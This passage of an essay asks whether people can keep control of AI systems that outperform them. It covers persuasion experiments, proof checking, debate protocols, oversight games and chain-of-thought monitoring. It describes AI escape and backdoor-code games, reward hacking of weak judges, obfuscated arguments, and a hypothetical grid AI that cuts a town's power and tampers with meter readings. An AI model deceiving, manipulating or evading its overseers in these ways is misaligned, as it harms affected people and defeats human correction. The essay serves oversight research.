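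Speed is the usual answer to all these limits. *the future will be weirder than that* argues that a superhuman AI working a hundred times faster than people could develop in about five years what might otherwise take 500. This is correct only if none of the work has to wait for the physical world. If a fraction s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

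With k = 100 and s = 0.1, the overall speedup is about 9, so 500 years of progress would take about 55 years. Even infinitely fast thinking could not push the speedup above 10. Better simulations might reduce s, and many copies of the AI could run experiments in parallel. Institutions would struggle to keep up with even a ninefold speedup. If a court took a year to decide the town's case, the grid would have gone through about nine years' worth of change by the time it ruled.

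### Copies, connections and delegated power

Copying gives AI an advantage that no human genius has. A company can run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows, and each copy has the same skills from the start. Copies with the same goals may also cooperate more easily than people do, since they don't need to bargain over pay or guard against cheating. But they also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all.

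In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) expects AIs to restrain one another, much as communities restrain their violent members. This is plausible for AIs from different developers with different goals, but less so for a thousand copies of the grid's AI.

Agar argues mainly from the difference between knowing and doing. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expects AIs to become capable agents gradually, which would give people many chances to correct clumsy ones. He grants that if a superintelligence set out to destroy humanity, people could probably do little about it. He is therefore reassured by how he expects AI to develop, and does not dispute the link between intelligence and power.

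Since 2016, it has also become easier for an AI to act on what it knows. AI models now write and run programs, and people keep connecting more equipment to computer networks. Even without a body, an AI could operate any valve, lock or transformer that accepts commands over a network. Skill at breaking into software therefore becomes more useful every year, and even freely downloadable models such as GLM 5.3 now have it.

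An AI may gain power without breaking into anything if people hand it control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases in practice. AI Futures Project replies that they are looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

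I think the best reply to the sceptics is that intelligence makes a system useful, and people put useful systems in charge of things, which gives those systems power. The grid's AI gained control of its switches this way. But the country chose to hand the switches over and could have kept some, so power gained by delegation does not follow automatically from the capability gap.

The two sides have moved somewhat closer. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later talk published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that their framework is right "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but argues that this would not make it a technology like any other.

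### Chess with an extra rook

Games make it possible to measure how much material advantage offsets a given advantage in skill. In chess, the stronger player can "give odds" by starting without a piece. The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero has developed versions of its engine that specialise in playing with fewer pieces than the opponent.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which 19 strong players played Leela bots for prize money. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while the bots moved at blitz (very fast) speed. One home computer played up to 12 of the games at once. In 31 games that it started without a rook, the bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

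An extra rook is an enormous advantage to most players, and with perfect play it would win every time. Few people can play that well for a whole game. All five winners scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players lost despite scoring 90–92%. The bot kept positions complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage, until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

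The table gives the estimated rating at which a human player could expect to break even, based on these and other games. For comparison, the international master title requires a rating of 2400 and the grandmaster title requires 2500.

| The bot starts without | Time for the human | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
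| A knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2600 |
| A rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |

The two-knight figure is the least certain, since it is based on five games and a judgment that the young opponents were underrated. The queen-for-knight figure comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which reports on a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed to win it. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won it, scoring 20 to 14 overall after losing more games than he won on the first day.

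People do much better against a chess engine when they have more time to think. If the engine starts without a rook, a master can hold their own in a slow game, but most of the world's top 50 players can't in a fast one. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates this difference at about 600 rating points. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent would score only about 3%. If the same holds outside chess, a rule that slowed an AI's decisions to a human pace might help people more than extra resources would.

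The handicap people need has also grown quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) estimated that the bot played at about a 2600 level when it gave up a knight in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. Two years later its successor was giving up a rook, which is worth more, and outscoring grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 by 39 wins to 9. These games were somewhat faster, so the comparison is rough. Still, a lead in resources that is safe against today's systems may not be enough a year later.

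Odds chess therefore supports both sides. A big enough advantage in material will make up for any gap in skill, but the side with more material needs skill to avoid mistakes that would lose its advantage.

The rules of chess restrict both players in ways that real conflicts do not. The people playing Leela could not consult another engine. With an extra rook and advice from an ordinary chess program, even beginners would win almost every game. Barak and Edelman make this point when they compare an AI with people who have AI tools. Leela, in turn, could not steal its opponent's pieces, build new ones or persuade the referee to change the rules. In a real conflict, a government could lose its power stations through a hacked control room, a bad contract or a minister who believes the wrong adviser.

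### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, people have beaten superhuman programs without any advantage in material. Players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it was not good at ordinary Go.

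It exploited a weakness in KataGo, which often fails to detect that an opponent is enclosing a ring of its stones until it is too late to save them. People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it to beat both KataGo and another top program, Leela Zero, while each examined 100,000 positions per move. Against Leela Zero, the researcher had roughly encircled the ring by move 133 but did not capture it until move 237, so the program had about a hundred moves to detect the threat. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. In one game against that bot, the researcher won despite giving it a head start of nine stones.

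KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker, using a larger, more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the retrained program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The retraining did not remove the weakness, but the lower win rate suggests that it made attacks harder.

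These results are evidence against the idea that the more capable side always wins. The Go program KataGo's high rating came from games against opponents who did not try to create rings of stones. A superintelligence might also have blind spots, perhaps ones that all its copies share.

People could not easily exploit such weaknesses, though. Wang and colleagues used a computer program to find the trick that beat KataGo, and the program practised against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. An AI in charge of a grid might notice an attack and adapt, and it might refuse to serve as a practice opponent. The attacking program could also lose as many practice games as it needed to without consequences, while a town whose hospital was waiting for power might get only one attempt.

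An AI could also use this trick against people. People have blind spots, cannot retrain themselves quickly, and talk to AI systems every day. An AI could look for bad arguments that still persuade them.

### Persuasion as a route to power

An AI with no money, machines or legal rights could acquire all of them if it could persuade people to hand them over. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with this, noting how hard it is to persuade a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. But adults, unlike dogs, follow arguments, which makes them easier to persuade with both good arguments and clever bad ones.

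In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate a human or the AI model GPT-4 online. Some debaters received basic information about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human debater of increasing its opponent's agreement with its position, though the margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform people.

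Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, one version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points.

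Tailoring messages to the individual, which had helped GPT-4 in the earlier debates, added less than half a point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. However, only 62% of the claims GPT-4o made under this instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to explain its success, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive.

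Unlike those two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In its four experiments, AI and humans tried to persuade almost 7,000 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

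| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI, even after coaching in which 43 of the debaters practised against it and saw what it would have said in their place. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

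The AI's advantage in persuasion came from speed. The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

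In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the same charity.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment comes closest to testing this, and the AI easily outperformed the human persuaders. But giving pennies to a well-known charity is a small sacrifice that many people are glad to make. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade an official to hand over control of a power station.

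### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Several results suggest diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, another ten points through size alone would require roughly two million times as much computing power. Each additional claim also helps less. In the 2026 experiments, an increase from about 12 claims per conversation to about 37 accompanied a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, the next 4 points would take more than 110 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, and there is a limit to how fast people can read.

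The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had disappeared after four and a half months. Outside a paid study, many people would have left the chat long before the AI had finished.

A model can also be made more persuasive without making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best methods they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, by having it draft at least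 12 replies each time and send the one that a second model rated most convincing.

If there is a limit to persuasion, it lies above the best human debaters, at least in written conversation. The evidence now supports AI Futures Project's argument that there was no reason to expect the limit to be exactly where human ability ends. But at equal speed the AI only matched the debaters, so its measured advantage came from speed. The experiments cannot show how persuasive an AI would be if it understood people far better than any person does. They also tested strangers in single conversations or a few separate ones. An adviser whom a minister has trusted for years, or one who can offer favours or make threats, might be much more persuasive.

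Average shifts in opinion are also a poor guide to the danger, because an AI seeking power would not need to convince most people. If it approached 3,000 officials, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in, it would have about a 95% chance of winning over at least one. However, almost 3,000 others could report the attempt.

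## Can people check the work of a system that outperforms them?

A persuasive AI is less dangerous if people can check what it tells them. According to premise 3 of the argument for impossibility, they cannot when the reasoning is beyond them. But checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime, and about ninety years passed before Leonhard Euler found a factor. Anyone with a pencil can confirm Euler's result by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417.

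AI models are also better at checking solutions than at producing them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested several models on hard coding and logic problems. The models solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. Guessing gets many yes-or-no judgments right, so the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest.

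### Proofs that nobody has to follow

The clearest cases come from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* describes how he found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Fable 5.

The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, another map of the same kind reverses the first one. The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three outputs are

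u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to both inputs. A patient school pupil could confirm that the two outputs match.

Finding the example was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, that 1,299 coefficients all have to cancel, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Others checked it with a similar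 program, Lean, the day it was announced.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed under them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it could. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break. People can check the proof without reading all this text. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says that producing such machine-checkable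 proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently.

People still have one job, which is to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the prize problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid only if the force is smooth. By 2023, two mathematicians had proved that infinite speeds were possible in a related set of equations under a messier force. If the Lean statement had left out the word "smooth", the proof might have passed every check but settled the wrong question.

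These results refute premise 3 as a general claim. People can be sure that a theorem is true without following the proof, and a cleverer author doesn't make the check less reliable unless the author finds a bug in the checking program. Using two independent programs, as mathematicians did for the Jacobian counterexample, makes that less likely. A correct proof can still be hard to read. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on related equations, called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

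### Why nobody can check a power cut this way

A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody can write one for "cutting off the town was justified". Engineers could formalise part of it by using the demand on each line that evening to calculate whether the network would have overloaded without the cut. But the calculation would depend on the AI's own records, and if those were false, even a valid proof wouldn't show what would have happened.

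The AI would also have to show that none of the other ways of saving the power was better. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether it was fair to cut off this town rather than the next one, which is not a question of fact. The network survived the evening, but that does not settle much either, because it might have survived without the cut.

Refuting the claim that there was no alternative is easier than it looks, because the town needs only one that would have worked. A sufficiently capable helper could look for it, and the town could then check that single option.

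### Two AIs argue and a weaker judge decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

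Suppose Alice claims that the power cut was necessary. Bob answers that idling the smelter would have freed enough electricity. Alice replies that the line from the smelter was already full, and Bob points to the line's meter, which showed 60% of capacity. The judge now only has to read that meter. A complete justification of the cut would branch into thousands of such arguments, but the debate follows only one of them. If both sides argue well, they end up on the branch where the disagreement matters most.

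The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, that is fast but can answer only easy questions.

A human judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an AI proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. If a second AI may then object, the first AI wins when there is an answer that the judge accepts for every objection the second could make. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, which extends the range of questions. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question,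 debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the prime numbers below a large limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. If the limit has 300 binary digits, counting the primes directly would take longer than the age of the universe, but about 300 rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

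In theory, a judge can get correct answers from systems with vastly more computing power than its own. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the claim that a capability gap must prevent people from evaluating decisions. But it relies on assumptions that may not hold for people and real AI systems, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

The original debate method assumes perfect play, so the honest side may need an astronomical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement with new rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. But these rules require the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, which can be extremely long.

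The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last, easy question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption and instead requires two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If each check let 30% of false claims through, five independent checks would let through only about 0.2%. But if the person made the same mistake every time, repeating the check would not help.

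Finally, the evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. The debate about the smelter ended with a meter reading. If the grid's AI can alter that reading, Bob's honesty doesn't help. A town that wanted to use debate would therefore need measuring equipment that the AI does not control.

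### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also hide an error where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. He has to pick a range at random, and he will probably pick the wrong one and lose.

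Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose on its own in earlier experiments with debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters on the wrong side building long, complicated arguments that the right side could not answer briefly. The grid's AI could justify the power cut in 5,000 plausible steps, and an honest rival might be almost certain that one of them was wrong but unable to identify it.

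Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice divides the argument into a few smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points for correctly identifying Bob's errors and loses points for false accusations.

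In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can give each statement a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one of them is false, and therefore that Alice's conclusion is false. Alice can gain only by showing that one of the 90% estimates is wrong. To do that, she would need to know where the factor is, and she lacks that information just as Bob did when he couldn't expose her lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match any dishonest Alice on average without needing vastly more computation. However, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can divide an argument into only a few claims at a time.

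An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be correct has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to make the conclusion unreliable. Stability also affects the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/4,096 of a point, which might be hard to detect in training.

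If Alice has only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, which makes sense if the main danger is a deceptive AI. But the same error could be dangerous for an electricity grid. The true explanation for the power cut might be a delicate chain of possible failures, and rejecting that explanation could lead to reconnecting the town and blacking out the region.

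In July 2026, a revised version of the paper fixed an error in the main theorem. The error came from the original definition of stability, and three researchers who were not among the original authors found it.

### Debates in front of human judges

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate helps people. Short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a story in a 2022 study, but longer debates did in a 2023 study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports how the 2023 researchers explained the difference: their judges could not read the story, could ask questions, and decided when the debate ended. A 2024 study found that debates between AI models also helped judges who could not see the story. Another study that year found less consistent benefits when the judges had the same information as the debaters.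 Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which would not help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot understand it.

These studies usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The town is in a similar position if it can only question the grid's own AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, reports an experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers of this kind, which made the judges less accurate.

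Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related question, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

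The improvement is encouraging, but with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. The most confident judgments were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

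Rhetorical tricks can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, faulty logic or sheer length. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a random sample of tricks might have had less effect. However, no AI had trained for thousands of rounds to find the tricks that work best on people, and one that had might have had more effect.

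Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The judges' explanations are a more useful clue, since those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nobody has shown that telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would make them more accurate, but it would be easy to try.

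### When a critic helps

AI models can also serve as judges, which would make oversight much cheaper. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When panels made up of copies of the same model discussed a case, members in a correct minority gave in more often than members in a mistaken minority. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

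Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7–16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

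In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the argument instead of checking it, a habit human judges could easily fall into. Where the critic did help, almost all the benefit came from its first objection, and further rounds of argument added nothing. One good critic may help the town more than a long hearing, provided that somebody tests the objection. However, a computer could verify the answers to all these problems, and Elasky and colleagues do not know whether the result extends to questions without such answers.

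An AI is harder to judge when it is trained on the judge's verdicts, because the training rewards any answer that fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model acted as a critic and argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained with an answer key.

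But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising the critic for exceeding a limit of at most 150 words. They expect debaters trained this way to end up manipulating the judge unless something restrains them. A similar limit removed the AI's lead over elite debaters in the persuasion experiments. However, some true objections cannot be stated in 150 words.

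### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues measured how these difficulties change with the capability gap. They studied four games between a Guard (the overseer) and a Houdini (the system being overseen), and estimated how often the Guard's side would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
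|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, so that result is barely better than chance. In the other three games, random play almost never wins.

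The effect of extra intelligence varied from game to game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis gained more, mainly because their sabotaged programs worked more often, though they were no better at hiding the sabotage. These are estimates from simplified games, and the Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to. Still, the results suggest that the design of a task can matter as much as the gap in intelligence, and that people should choose tasks in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent.

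In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. People do not oversee the strongest system directly. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed. The figures in the table already assume that the Guard's side uses the best number of steps.

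Suppose the total gap is 1,200 points and people divide it into n equal steps. Let a be the Guard's home advantage, meaning the rating lead it would have in this game over a Houdini of equal general ability. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, the Elo formula gives

chance of success at each step = 1 / (1 + 10^((1200/n − a)/400))

and the chance that the whole ladder holds is this number multiplied by itself n times.

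| Guard's home advantage | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| 400 points | 1% | 12.5% | 19% | 14% |
| 800 points | 9% | 75% | 83% | 81% |

Without a home advantage for the Guard, small steps make things worse. Each 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, so three in a row succeed only 0.08% of the time. With an advantage of 800 points, the Guard has a 91% chance of winning each step, and all three succeed about 75% of the time. More steps help only up to a point. Going from six steps to twelve makes each one safer but lowers the overall chance of success, because there are more chances to fail.

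So oversight can still work across a large total gap if the task favours the overseer strongly enough. But even the best ladder in the table fails about one time in six. If people had to build a new ladder for each of four generations of AI, the chance that all four succeeded would be slightly below half.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on each other, which could reduce errors or make them worse. An untrustworthy system that passes the third step is the worrying case, because it would oversee the fourth and might deliberately approve an untrustworthy successor. A check outside the chain of overseers, such as a proof checker or a meter, would be valuable at that point because it would not inherit the error.

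### Training a strong model with weak supervision

Some researchers try to make a strong AI behave well without anyone checking its best work. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) defines weak-to-strong generalization as a stronger model learning from a weaker one and ending up better than its teacher. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the answers, including the mistakes, of a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers. This probably worked because GPT-4 could already produce most of the right answers, and the weak teacher only had to show it what the task was.

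Later work has shown when this approach fails. Oh and colleagues analysed simple neural networks mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's errors early in training but can get worse if training continues too long. Burns and colleagues had also recommended stopping early. However, choosing when to stop requires knowing how accurate the student is, and people who need weak supervision usually lack the correct answers to measure this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes from a statistical model that a student trained this way does not reliably approach the truth even with unlimited data, because the teacher's errors are systematic.

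Newer methods try to reduce the damage. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that training can rely less on the weak teacher for those questions. The classifier worked to some extent on subjects and difficulty levels it had not seen in training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that drawing cleaner training examples from the weak models consistently improved results.

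Researchers can measure success in such experiments because they have the correct answers, which they would not have with a superintelligence. The strong model might learn to do what its teachers intended, or it might learn to predict what they would approve of, including their mistakes. These behaviors look the same in every case that the teachers judge correctly. A grid AI trained this way might make better decisions than any engineer, but the town would still need another way to find out whether the power cut was a good decision.

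## Can people still monitor today's most capable systems?

Debates and proof checkers help only once somebody knows there is a decision to examine, which requires people to watch the AI at work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

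People cannot read everything AI agents produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Developers therefore typically use one advanced AI to monitor another. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor reviews the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them, so that it can stop the agent from doing harm.

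### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text for signs of trouble. If the grid's AI wrote that residents would probably blame the storm, a monitor could alert an engineer before the power went out. A list of the switches the AI had opened would reveal much less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs.

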